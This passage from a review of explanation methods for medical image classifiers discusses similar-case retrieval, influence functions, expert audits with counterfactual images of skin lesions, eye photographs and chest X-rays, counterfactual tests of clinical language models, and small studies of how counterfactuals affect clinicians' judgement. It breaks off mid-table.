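Its labels are also patterns rather than diagnoses, such as honeycombing (clusters of small cysts in scarred lung) and ground-glass opacity (a hazy area). Several diseases can produce either pattern, so the radiologist still has to work out which disease the patient has. The tool lists possible diagnoses with links to Radiopaedia, an online reference work, so any benefit from the tool may come from this list as much as from the similar cases.

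The orbital tool works from a single slice that the radiologist selects in the hospital's ordinary image viewer. One click opens a page of diseases sorted by similarity, and the radiologist can browse cases from 77 of them.

### Which cases reach the screen

In the earlier invented example of a lesion that a classifier labels "melanoma, 70%", the program has ranked the eight nearest archived cases and has room to display five.

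| Distance | Confirmed diagnosis | Unrestricted retrieval | Label-restricted retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Naevus | Shown | |
| 0.24 | Melanoma | Shown | Shown |
| 0.26 | Naevus | Shown | |
| 0.30 | Naevus | Shown | |
| 0.33 | Melanoma | Shown | Shown |
| 0.41 | Melanoma | | Shown |
| 0.45 | Melanoma | | Shown |
| 0.52 | Melanoma | | Shown |

For a lesion that the classifier labels a melanoma, unrestricted retrieval shows three naevi and two melanomas. Label-restricted retrieval shows five melanomas, but it would have shown five naevi if the classifier had labelled the same lesion a naevus, so its results cannot contradict the classifier's prediction.

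The distances still show that the five melanomas are less close matches, with an average of 0.39 compared with 0.27 for the unrestricted five. A program could print these distances, but a dermatologist cannot tell whether 0.39 is far unless she also learns how far apart two melanomas usually are.

Xu and colleagues used label-restricted retrieval in their dermatology experiments. Their program ranked training images by cosine distance and displayed three with the predicted diagnosis, two from patients with the same skin tone and one from a patient with the opposite skin tone. The skin-tone rule adds variety, but the third image may be a poorer match than others that were not displayed.

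Unrestricted retrieval has its own weakness, because the count of diagnoses depends on how many cases fit on the screen. Naevi lead by two to one among the first three cases, tie with melanomas among the first six, and trail by three to five among the first eight. The count also depends on the mix of diagnoses in the archive. The images that Xu and colleagues collected included 24,746 naevi and 8,686 melanomas, and five drawn at random from these would contain 3.7 naevi on average. In such an archive, three naevi among the five nearest cases would be slightly fewer than expected by chance, so "three out of five" should not be read as a 60% probability that the lesion is a naevus.

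A program could instead show the few nearest cases of each plausible diagnosis. In the example, the dermatologist would see melanomas at 0.24, 0.33 and 0.41 beside naevi at 0.21, 0.26 and 0.30, and could judge which group her patient's lesion resembles. The lung tool does something similar with its three patterns.

### What a retrieved case says about the model

A dermatologist who sees a melanoma from an earlier case displayed beside her patient's lesion may conclude that the two look alike, that the classifier represents them similarly, or that the earlier case led the classifier to its answer. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and she can't tell from the photographs alone which one is justified.

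Only people can establish that two lesions look alike to people. Showing that the classifier represents them alike requires an embedding from the classifier itself, because distances in a separate search network's embedding don't measure how the classifier represents lesions. Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, compared chest X-rays using the 1,024 numbers that a classifier computes just before its answer. The classifier calculates its score from those numbers, so it will probably give two very close cases similar scores. A confirmed naevus at a distance of 0.21 may therefore be a case that the classifier would also label a melanoma, and the dermatologist would have learned something about where it goes wrong.

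Neither kind of distance shows that an archived case affected the prediction. Silva and colleagues drew their archive from test images, which could not have affected the prediction because the classifier had not been trained on them. The same would be true if a hospital used its own records to illustrate the output of a classifier trained elsewhere. Xu and colleagues retrieved training images, which could have affected their model, but their closeness to the patient's image does not prove that they did.

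Influence functions address the causal question directly. They estimate how the model's output for this patient would change if a particular training case had counted for more, or had been missing, without actually retraining the model. For a training case *z* and the patient's image *x*, the standard estimate is

influence(*z*, *x*) = −∇*L*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the loss on the training case *z* changes as the model's internal settings change, and ∇*L*(*x*) describes the same for the patient's image *x*. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the settings would shift if *z* had more weight. When *L*(*x*) is the loss for the label "melanoma", a negative result means that giving *z* more weight would make the model more confident in that label.

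The training cases that most influence a prediction need not be the nearest ones. If the patient's photograph contains a pen mark, the most influential cases might be melanomas that look quite different but also have pen marks, which would be worth knowing. However, the formula for estimating influence assumes that training has settled at a single best solution. This is not true of deep networks, so for them the estimate can be far from the result of retraining without the case. Influence is also usually spread over thousands of cases, so five of them may explain very little of the prediction.

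ProtoPNet, a 2019 design for image classifiers, makes predictions by comparing new images with patches of training images, so a display of those patches shows comparisons that produced the prediction. During training, the network learns a small set of prototypes for each diagnosis and ties each one to a patch of a real training image. For a new image, it measures how strongly the best-matching patch resembles each prototype, multiplies each result by a learned weight and adds them up to score each diagnosis. If the melanoma prototypes contribute 2.1 and 1.4 and the naevus prototypes 1.8 and 0.9, the network predicts melanoma, with a score of 3.5 against 2.7 for naevus.

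The doctor may still not see what the patches have in common, because the network can match them by colour, texture or something she would dismiss. Developers also have to build prototypes into the classifier from the start, whereas they can add a nearest-neighbour search to a finished product. This may be why the dermatology and radiology tools described here use nearest neighbours.

### When retrieved cases change the prediction

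Retrieval can also produce the diagnosis. In the simplest version, described in *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (2019), the program gives the new image the diagnosis of its nearest neighbour. More recent systems combine retrieval with a trained model. For example, the Retrieval Augmented Medical Diagnosis System (2025) weighs the diagnoses of similar images alongside a classifier's prediction to produce a final score. Its developers intend hospitals with different patients to adjust the weighting instead of retraining the whole classifier.

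Such a system can combine the classifier's output with the retrieved cases in a simple weighted average. The classifier gives the lesion a 70% probability of melanoma, and two of the five nearest cases (40%) are melanomas. With equal weights, the final score is 55%. The neighbours would need more than two-thirds of the weight to bring it below 50%. With label-restricted retrieval, all the neighbours would be melanomas and the score would rise to 85%, but only because the model's own answer was counted twice. A system that includes retrieved cases in its score therefore has to use unrestricted retrieval.

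A model can also use retrieved cases to make its prediction. Hou and colleagues (2025) designed a model that retrieves training samples similar to a lung nodule and uses information from them to predict whether the nodule is malignant. *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models* (2025) tested CLARE, a system that gives retrieved images and their reports to a model that handles both images and text. When the model had only this retrieved material and not the patient's own image, its accuracy was still 0.32 above random guessing.

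That result confirms that neighbours contain diagnostic information, but it also shows how much they can influence a prediction. The researchers found patients for whom one retrieved image led to the right diagnosis and another to a wrong one. In a system like this, a clinician should not treat agreement between the similar cases and the prediction as a second opinion, since the cases helped produce the prediction.

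### Scoring the results

The most common score is precision, the share of retrieved cases that have the patient's true diagnosis. In the worked example, the five unrestricted cases score 60% if the lesion is a naevus and 40% if it is a melanoma. Precision is nearly meaningless for label-restricted retrieval, because all five cases match when the classifier is right and none match when it is wrong. Average precision therefore equals the classifier's accuracy. The laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study saw a model that was right on ten of twelve images, so its similar cases would have scored 83% even if the program had picked them at random from the predicted class.

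Choe and colleagues tested whether the scans their program retrieved were actually similar. They took 50 patients whose lungs looked unchanged after about three years and checked whether the program, given the later scan, would retrieve the earlier one from an archive of 600. The earlier scan came first for 40% of patients and was among the first five for 68%. Two chest radiologists then rated the five retrieved scans for each patient on a five-point scale, without knowing the program's ranking. They gave 64.8% of the scans a 4 or 5, where 4 meant that two or three features were similar and 5 meant that all were. The share fell from 81% for the program's first result to 50% for its fifth, so scans the program ranked higher did tend to look more similar to the radiologists.

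The 64.8% figure averages two quite different results, 53.2% from one radiologist and 76.4% from the other. It also includes 34 earlier scans of the same patients among the 250 retrieved. If both radiologists rated all 34 of those 4 or 5, the share among scans from other people would be about 59%. The radiologists judged mainly emphysema and airway walls, which are also most of what the program measures, so their agreement with it is less surprising. The study did not test whether the retrieved scans would help with diagnosis.

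Other scores take the order of the results into account. Silva and colleagues asked a radiologist to rank ten archived X-rays by how closely each matched a new one in disease and severity. They compared the program's order with the radiologist's using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG):

DCG = Σ (2^*rel*ᵢ − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1),  nDCG = DCG / DCG of the perfect order

The relevance *rel*ᵢ of the image in position *i* runs from 5.5 for the radiologist's best match down to 1 for the worst. The logarithm reduces the credit for images further down the list. A perfect order scores 1. With these relevance values, ten images in random order score 0.70 on average, and even the reverse of the radiologist's order scores 0.51. The best method in the study scored above 0.88 on four of its five pneumonia tests, which is clearly better than chance, though by less than it would seem if the scale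 started at zero.

That method made a heat map of each X-ray and compared the heat maps, which kept the search focused on the regions that mattered for the disease. Another method used a network with built-in attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of an image to weight more heavily. This network was the best classifier for pneumonia but ranked similar cases less well than a plain network did. With five test images, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that an accurate classifier will also find good similar cases.

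Good retrieval scores may not predict usefulness. In a study with radiologists, Rumberger and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well a retrieval tool found cases of a disease and how accurately the radiologists diagnosed it.

### Looking alike and being alike

Two chest X-rays can match in body shape, position and exposure while only one shows disease. In an example from Silva and colleagues involving pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the radiologist ranked ten archived X-rays for disease and placed last the one that looked most like the new image overall. Of their four methods, a standard formula that compares whole images without using any information about disease performed worst for both diseases.

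Training on diagnoses narrows this gap, but the kind of similarity that matters depends on the clinician's question. According to Spada and colleagues, a radiologist making a diagnosis cares about the form of a lesion, one monitoring treatment cares how its volume has changed, and one in an emergency department cares where it is and how urgent it is. They report that current systems combine all these features into one distance, and that none lets the user choose which kind of similarity to search for.

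Clinicians most need reminders of rare diseases, but the archive has the fewest examples of them. If it contains only two cases of a disease, a display of five can include at most two correct ones, and the program has had little chance to learn what those cases share. The images that Xu and colleagues collected included 248 photographs of Lyme disease and about 100 times as many of naevi. Sorting the page by disease, as the orbital tool does, at least prevents a common condition from filling every place. Retrieval also has an advantage over classification for rare diseases, because a hospital can add a new disease by adding confirmed cases to the archive. *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* describes a study of magnified skin images in which retrieval was about as accurate as classification and better at recognising diseases that the network had not been trained on.

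Labels can be wrong even when the match is good. Silva and colleagues used an archive whose labels came from the text of radiology reports. Their main radiologist thought pneumonia was possible in several X-rays labelled as free of it, and did not consider any chest X-ray enough to settle the diagnosis. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) has cleaner labels, with 98.1% of diagnoses found correct in a check. If errors at that rate were independent, about one in eleven five-case displays would still contain a wrong diagnosis. The dataset also illustrates a problem with scoring. A program gets credit only for finding the annotated pairs, so returning another image that a doctor would find just as similar counts as a failure.

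Scans can look similar because of the scanner rather than the patient. Machines and settings differ in contrast, noise and sharpness, and an embedding may record these differences along with the disease, so the nearest cases could be scans from the same machine. If one hospital in the archive treats most of the cancers, its scanner's texture would look like a sign of cancer. Rumberger and colleagues took the sensible precautions of training on scans from several manufacturers' machines and keeping the Californian hospital's cases for a separate test. Choe and colleagues' archive held scans from several models of scanner made by two manufacturers, but all the scans followed one protocol, so the study cannot show how well the search would work with different settings. The 108 scans that Röhrich and colleagues used to test the lung tool came from a single scanner, so the test does not show how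 well the tool would work on new scans from other machines.

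## Expert audits of medical models with counterfactual images

A classifier can learn to rely on a scanner's image texture or a clinic's lighting as easily as a search program can, and testing it on images from the same hospitals may not reveal the fault. In expert audits, clinicians look for such faults by studying many counterfactuals made for one classifier.

### Five skin classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues published a detailed audit of this kind, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023, after releasing a preprint that May. They examined how five classifiers separate melanomas from harmless lesions that look like them. Two, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps. ModelDerm is an academic classifier, and a later version has European approval. DeepDerm is a reconstruction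 of an academic model once praised as "dermatologist-level", and the fifth is a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. None of the five did well on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics that were not in their training data, which was a good reason to look for faults.

The researchers trained two generators for each classifier, one on dermoscopic images (magnified views through a special lens) and one on ordinary clinical photographs. The generator produced two versions of each original photograph, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. Dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, not with the original. If a generator slightly blurs every image it produces, the blur appears in both versions, so the dermatologists don't mistake it for a feature the classifier uses.

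DeGrave and colleagues, who generated their images with GANs, also changed the discriminator. In the earlier version of their method, the discriminator compared each generated image only with real images that had received the target score, which encouraged the generator to copy features the classifier does not use. The new discriminator used real images of every kind, which removed that pressure.

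An image stayed in the audit only if, for all five classifiers, its two versions fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold and neither dermatologist saw drawing errors. The final set had 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, giving 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Two dermatologists annotated the pairs separately, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was the malignant one. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then recorded every difference they could see. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words, which the team grouped into a list for the remaining pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take one dermatologist about 24 hours.

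| Difference between the two versions | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment lines | Affected DeepDerm and both apps on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Affected some, mainly the competition model | Yes |
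| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction varied by classifier | Not in diagnostic guidelines |
| More prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Pinker image | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | No established use |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical photographs | No established use |

Some of the doubtful features could carry real information. Brown spots may reflect years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. The pink tint is harder to justify as a medical sign because it often covered the whole image evenly, as a change in lighting or camera settings would. Darker surrounding skin, the most worrying feature, affected all five classifiers and was most prominent for the competition model, which had trained only on light skin. The generators could not separate skin tone from lighting, so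 the audit doesn't establish which of them mattered. Relying on either could harm patients with dark skin, since many cameras reproduce light skin more accurately.

The dermatologists' counts measure how often a feature differed within image pairs, not how strongly it affects a classifier. Pinkness differed most often in the competition model's pairs (42%), but DeepDerm's scores changed the most when the researchers tinted real images. A feature can be counted often because it is relevant to many photographs, because the generator produces it easily or because dermatologists readily notice it.

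Sensible-looking features don't guarantee accuracy either. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanomas.

### One attribute at a time

The dermatologists had to separate several changes in each pair of images, but Lang and colleagues used StylEx to show their experts one attribute at a time. Their study covered eight prediction tasks on eye photographs and chest X-rays. To choose the attributes, the program counted the images in which changing a setting moved the classifier's output by more than 0.15. It kept the settings with the highest counts and discarded any that raised the output in some images and lowered it in others.

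A panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and clinical specialists discussed the resulting animations. An ophthalmologist described the changes in the eye images, and a cardiothoracic radiologist described those in the X-rays. The panel then compared each attribute with the medical literature and with what it knew about how the images had been collected.

Cataract was a useful control because doctors can see it in a photograph. StylEx found the spokes that one type of cataract forms in the lens and a dimmer red reflection from the eye, both known signs. For low haemoglobin, it found that blood vessels on the white of the eye were harder to see, also a known sign, and that eyeliner was thicker. The classifier had also learned to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner raised its estimate that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel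 concluded that eyeliner was probably a proxy for sex.

The panel treated some unfamiliar attributes as hypotheses for research. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, possibly because diabetes often accompanies disease of the eyelid glands. More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina raised the predicted probability that a patient was male, although earlier research had suggested the opposite.

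This sorting depends heavily on what explanations the panel can think of, and a good panel can explain almost any result. A pale ring around the cornea, which usually comes with age, lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel suggested that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving healthier old people in the data. That may be right, but the panel could have explained the opposite result more easily. For the X-ray finding, the article's abstract links predictions of abnormality to underexposure, while its results section links them to overexposure. The proposed explanation, that sicker patients have X-rays from portable machines, whose exposure varies more, would also fit either result.

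Lang and colleagues report that experts could not interpret some of the attributes. In *Explaining counterfactual images*, a commentary on the dermatology audit, Traynis (2023) also emphasises physicians' role in identifying medically meaningful features. She served on Lang and colleagues' panel.

### Do ophthalmologists read the generated images correctly?

Ilanchezian and colleagues tested the realism of their generated retinal photographs with six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, who spotted the generated image 36.3% of the time. The 95% interval, 31.7% to 41.1%, includes the 33.3% expected from guessing. The same ophthalmologists spotted images from an older method 90.4% of the time, so the test could detect poor images. The ophthalmologists also did better than chance on cross-sectional scans of the retina, spotting 66.7% of those that the program had altered to look normal.

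Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to need a referral. For a counterfactual, the correct answer was the class the program had tried to produce. The ophthalmologists were right on 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals (p = 0.6). The researchers took this small difference as a sign that the program's changes were clinically meaningful.

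A p-value of 0.6 means that a difference at least this large would often occur by chance if the two kinds of image were equally easy to grade, but it does not show that they are. The odds ratio for counterfactuals compared with real photographs was 0.83 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.65). If the true accuracy on real photographs is 81%, the odds of a correct grade are 0.81/0.19, or 4.26. Multiplying these odds by the two ends of the interval gives 1.75 and 7.03, so the result is compatible with an accuracy on counterfactuals anywhere between 64% and 88%.

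With 100 gradings of each kind, a study would miss a true fall from 81% to 71% about six times in ten. To show equivalence, researchers decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to lie within that margin. A margin of five percentage points would require roughly 1,100 independent gradings of each kind. The 200 gradings in this study were not independent, since the same five people graded the same 40 images.

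The choice of images also affected the comparison. The selected counterfactuals were some of the program's best, since more than five participants in the realism test had mistaken each one for a real photograph. But the real set included a few severe cases, which are easier to grade.

Even a proper demonstration of equivalence would not show what the classifier relies on. If the classifier detected disease from a clinic's logo in the corner of the photograph, a counterfactual that changed only the logo would expose the fault. It would do badly in the grading test, though, because ophthalmologists would still see a healthy retina. A generator that always drew textbook haemorrhages would do well in the test and hide the fault. Ilanchezian and colleagues mention auditing only as a possible use of their images, alongside teaching and patient education. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals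 using Causal Explanations* warns that, in an audit, a highly realistic image may obscure the evidence the classifier used.

### When the generator misleads the auditor

The main objection to auditing with generated images is that the generator's flaws can mislead experts about the classifier. If the generator adds a feature of its own, experts may wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on it. They may also never discover that the classifier relies on a particular feature if the generator cannot draw it.

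*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds a disease to a normal chest X-ray in response to a written request. The researchers then observe how a classifier's scores change. The edits are not optimised to change the classifier's answer, so they are counterfactuals only in a looser sense. A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited X-rays without seeing the requests. They judged about 93% realistic, and for six of the eight conditions they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images.

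The edited X-rays often showed an enlarged heart that nobody had requested. It appeared in 92% of the X-rays with added fluid in the lungs, which is medically reasonable because heart failure often causes both. It also appeared in 35% to 50% of the X-rays for each of the other conditions. When Cooke and colleagues tested four existing classifiers, adding one disease changed the scores for all the others, which they interpreted as reliance on shortcuts. That is plausible for many of the changes. However, if a classifier reports an enlarged heart after the program has added a hernia, it may be correct, because the edit may have enlarged the heart too.

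To check their findings further, DeGrave and colleagues retrained generators from scratch and found that the same attributes differed between the benign and malignant versions. The findings are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but generators with the same design and training images could share a bias.

In their better check, the researchers used a formula instead of a generator to shift the colour of all 20,260 real dermoscopic images, and recorded each classifier's output. Pinker images received lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm, by as much as 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher scores from Scanoma, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is strong evidence that colour affects the scores. No comparable formula can add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else, so the evidence for most of the other attributes still depends on the generators.

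Researchers can also test an audit on images with a known artefact. If they plant an artefact and the classifier learns to use it, the audit should find it. This is one of the few ways to test for omissions, though an audit that finds a conspicuous mark may still miss a faint texture. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar, Fathi and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactuals to score how far a classifier relied on both simulated and real artefacts.

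Researchers can also use separate classifiers to check whether a generator has changed only what it was supposed to. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) altered the apparent direction from which X-rays were taken. The classifiers found the intended direction in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but their results for fluid around the lungs matched the patient's original status in only 72.6%. Because the classifiers also make mistakes on real X-rays, the last figure doesn't measure how often the generator added or removed fluid.

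To correct the suspected shortcuts, Cooke and colleagues trained a new classifier on both real and edited X-rays, so that it would learn to tell the diseases apart. On real X-rays from other hospitals, it detected five of the six diseases better than a classifier trained only on the real images. This is indirect evidence that the shortcuts were real, because there would be less reason to expect an improvement if they had existed only in the generated images. However, extra training images can also help for other reasons.

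Audits with counterfactual images are better at confirming a suspected fault than at showing that a classifier has none. An auditor who finds no dependence on pen marks would also need evidence that the image generator could add and remove them before concluding that the classifier ignores them.

### Asking a language model what would change its answer

Auditors of clinical language models don't need image generators because the cases are written in words. *MedEinst* (2026) tests whether a model changes its diagnosis between two nearly identical cases. In one example, the patient's history changes from a collapsed lung to a clot in a deep vein, while the long description of symptoms stays the same. The system in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) removes or modifies groups of findings and measures how much the probability of the original diagnosis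 changes.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) had six language models answer 150 medical exam questions. They then gave each model a different target answer for each question and asked it to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that answer correct. The model also had to answer the rewritten question.

In one question about the first dose of heparin, an anticlotting drug, for a man weighing 50 kg, the correct answer was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units and the target answer was 3,000. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, changed his weight to 100 kg, which gives the target dose. In a case of bowel disease, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not change the answer.

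Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) to change a case so that its answer changed were valid. MedGemma answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly and made a valid change for 63.3%. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B answered 81.6% correctly but made a valid change for only 10.0%. In 57.3% of the failures, the change was too weak or irrelevant to alter the answer, and in another 26.0% the model changed too much of the case.

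Purkayastha and colleagues tested whether a model could propose a counterfactual change itself, which differs from explaining a single prediction. A counterfactual found by a search program, by contrast, describes how the model behaves. MedGemma's success with heparin shows that it could apply the dosing formula to a new weight, but does not prove that it used the formula for its original answer. Similarly, a failed attempt does not reveal which findings produced the original answer.

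The low success rate may partly reflect the choice of target, which was always the first answer option that differed from the model's own, however unsuitable. In the heparin question, a target of 30 units would have required the man to weigh 1 kg. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, also judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900 attempts, and no clinicians checked the results. All six models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

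Purkayastha and colleagues also tested changes that should usually make no difference. They added a patient's race and sex to the start of each question, and the answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Some additions contradicted the case, such as one that described a 25-year-old woman as a 45-year-old man. The models also ran at a setting that lets answers vary between runs, so the figure does not isolate the effect of race or sex.

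### From a fault in the model to a patient's diagnosis

Audits of image classifiers are most useful to people who can change the classifier or the conditions in which it is used. A developer who learns that eyeliner affects predictions of low haemoglobin can collect different photographs or retrain the classifier. A regulator can require tests under different lighting and on different skin tones, as DeGrave and colleagues recommend. These steps might eventually improve diagnoses, but the audits did not measure this. The dermatologists described differences between generated images, and nobody compared their diagnoses of patients with and without the counterfactuals.

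Knowing why a classifier gave an answer may not help a doctor correct it. In one of DeGrave and colleagues' examples, the classifier Scanoma labelled a harmless lesion malignant partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the research team found the lesion worrying for the same reasons and would have taken a biopsy. In another false alarm, a lack of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin influenced Scanoma's answer. A doctor who saw that explanation would have more reason to doubt the answer.

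An audit also describes tendencies across many images, while a doctor has to decide about one. Lang and colleagues caution that their method may not consistently explain a particular output, and they do not offer it as a tool for clinical practice. A dermatologist who knows that DeepDerm gives pinker images lower malignancy scores might catch a melanoma it has missed. She might also reject a correct benign result because the photograph is pink, and order an unnecessary biopsy. The audit does not show which would happen more often.

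## Experiments on how counterfactuals change judgement

Only a few experiments have tested how counterfactuals affect people's judgement. Most of them asked participants what they thought of the explanations or how far they trusted the model. Only one experiment scored clinicians' decisions with and without counterfactuals, and it had only seven clinicians.

### Therapists and wrong scores

Lee and Chew recruited seven therapists, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with none. The participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. For each video, they scored the arm's range of motion or the patient's use of other joints to compensate, for example by leaning the trunk.

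Participants first scored each case on their own, then saw the model's score with an explanation and gave a final score. One version of the explanation was a chart of the three most influential measurements, comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other version added counterfactual sentences to the same kind of chart. Each participant made eight assessments with each version, and the model was wrong in five of the eight. An expert therapist's scores served as the correct answers.

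| Result with counterfactuals, compared with the chart alone | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 fewer, of 35 | 28 fewer, of 50 |
| Right outputs accepted | 6 fewer, of 21 | 4 fewer, of 30 |
| Correct decisions | 5 more, of 56 | 24 more, of 80 |
| Fall in accuracy (F1 score) after seeing wrong outputs | 2.8 points instead of 8.6 | 14.0 points instead of 18.0 |
| Time per decision | 70 seconds instead of 49 | 80 seconds instead of 63 |

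The paper's abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%, but that figure is the net gain in correct decisions (29 of 136). Participants accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs (46%) and 10 fewer of the 51 right ones (20%). Therapists' acceptance fell by 31 percentage points for wrong outputs and 29 points for right ones, which looks more like general suspicion than an ability to tell the two apart. Laypeople were more selective, with falls of 56 and 13 points.

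The therapists still benefited overall because the model was wrong so often. If the same changes applied to a model that was right 90% of the time, in every 100 cases the therapists would avoid about three wrong answers and reject about 26 right ones. They would break even with a model that was right about 52% of the time. The models in the experiment did much better than that on the full set of videos, with F1 scores of 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. Therapists who knew a model was usually right would probably reject fewer of its answers, and six decisions by seven people are a weak basis for any projection. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that counterfactuals would help therapists who use an accurate model.

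The results are also hard to reconcile. Laypeople's rate of accepting wrong outputs was 56 points lower with counterfactuals, yet their accuracy fell only four points less between first and final scores. If the counterfactuals had caused the whole difference in acceptance, the difference in how far accuracy fell should have been much larger. Perhaps participants' first scores already differed between the versions because one set of videos was easier. Participants may also have rejected a wrong score and chosen another wrong one, since the scale had three levels. The change from first to final score is the better measure of the explanations' effect, and it suggests a much smaller benefit.

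Lee and Chew did not test a version that showed the model's score without an explanation, so the counterfactuals may have reduced over-reliance, or the chart may have increased it and the counterfactuals only partly reversed the increase. The version with counterfactuals also had more to read. Therapists spent 21 seconds longer on each decision with it, and any extra text that slowed them down might have had a similar effect.

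Participants rated the chart alone as more useful, less effortful and less frustrating (p < 0.01 for all three). One therapist said that the counterfactual text "could be more confusing", while another valued it as a second view. When Lee and Chew asked directly which version they preferred, participants were about evenly divided.

### Confidence in right and wrong predictions

Cohen and colleagues tested their Latent Shift videos with two radiologists, who had 2 and 12 years of experience. One appears from the initials to be a co-author. The radiologists looked at 240 chest X-rays, 40 for each of six findings. The classifier had reported the finding in every X-ray and was wrong about half of them. The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three kinds of heat map and once with the video and a heat map made from it. Each time, they rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction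 from 1 to 5.

An ideal explanation would raise confidence in right predictions and lower it in wrong ones. With the videos, confidence in right predictions rose by an average of 0.15 points (p = 0.01), equivalent to 15 in every 100 ratings moving up one step. Confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.04 points instead of falling, but this change could easily be chance (p = 0.57).

The study does not establish that the videos raised confidence only when the AI's prediction was right. The changes in confidence for right and wrong predictions differ by 0.11 points. If all the ratings were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.07 to +0.29, so the videos may have affected both equally. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for the wrong predictions, and they say the result raises concerns about overconfidence. They add that some of the labels may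 have been wrong, in which case the radiologists were right to trust some of the predictions counted as wrong.

An extended abstract about the same experiment, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), gives results for individual findings. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 points when the classifier was right and fell by 0.15 when it was wrong, as one would want. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin to deliver drugs, for a mass. In the video the port shrank, so the radiologist could see what the classifier had reacted to. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the corresponding changes were +0.23 and −0.03. Masses and atelectasis had the two best results out of six, each from 40 ratings of right predictions and 40 of wrong ones, so a new study might not find the same pattern.

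The radiologists did not make a diagnosis with either aid, and a 0.15 change in confidence may never alter what a radiologist writes in a report. The experiment also included no X-rays where the classifier had missed a disease. A missed cancer can do more harm than a false alarm, and a video explaining a negative answer would have to add disease to the X-ray instead of removing it.

### What residents and physicians thought of the explanations

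Singla and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 radiology residents about a classifier that detects an enlarged heart. Each resident diagnosed six chest X-rays, saw the classifier's decision and said whether they agreed. They then rated how well they understood the decision, first with no explanation and then with three explanations in random order: a heat map, a video from an older GAN method, and a video from the researchers' own counterfactual method.

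On a five-point scale, average understanding was 3.14 with no explanation, 3.31 with the heat map, 3.24 with the older method and 3.72 with the new one. Only the new method was significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.018), and it was not significantly better than the heat map. The residents chose the new method as the most helpful explanation in 57% of responses. The analysis treated the 72 ratings of each explanation as separate observations although they came from 12 people, so the p-value is probably too small. The residents always saw the condition with no explanation first, which could also have affected the comparison.

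The residents' written comments help explain the ratings. Some said the heat map covered part of the heart but not the border, which they needed to see to judge the heart's size. The new video showed the border moving. But in 17 responses about that video, residents mentioned changes in density or other features unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to use these features, though the generator could also have introduced them.

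In 23 responses about decisions shown without an explanation, residents either linked their good understanding of the decision to its being correct or assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did. One resident assumed that it was "just measuring the width of the heart compared to the thorax". A high rating for understanding can therefore partly reflect agreement, and a clinician who agrees with a wrong answer may feel that she understands it. The survey measured only the residents' opinions, because they gave no second diagnosis after seeing the explanations.

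In another study, physicians judged the counterfactuals themselves. *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals* (Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) used 48 hours of vital signs from intensive-care patients to predict who would soon need a ventilator or a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Three physicians each rated 40 counterfactuals without knowing which of two methods had produced them. They marked whether each was plausible and relevant, meaning that the opposite prediction would be right for a patient who matched it.

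| Prediction | New method | DiCE |
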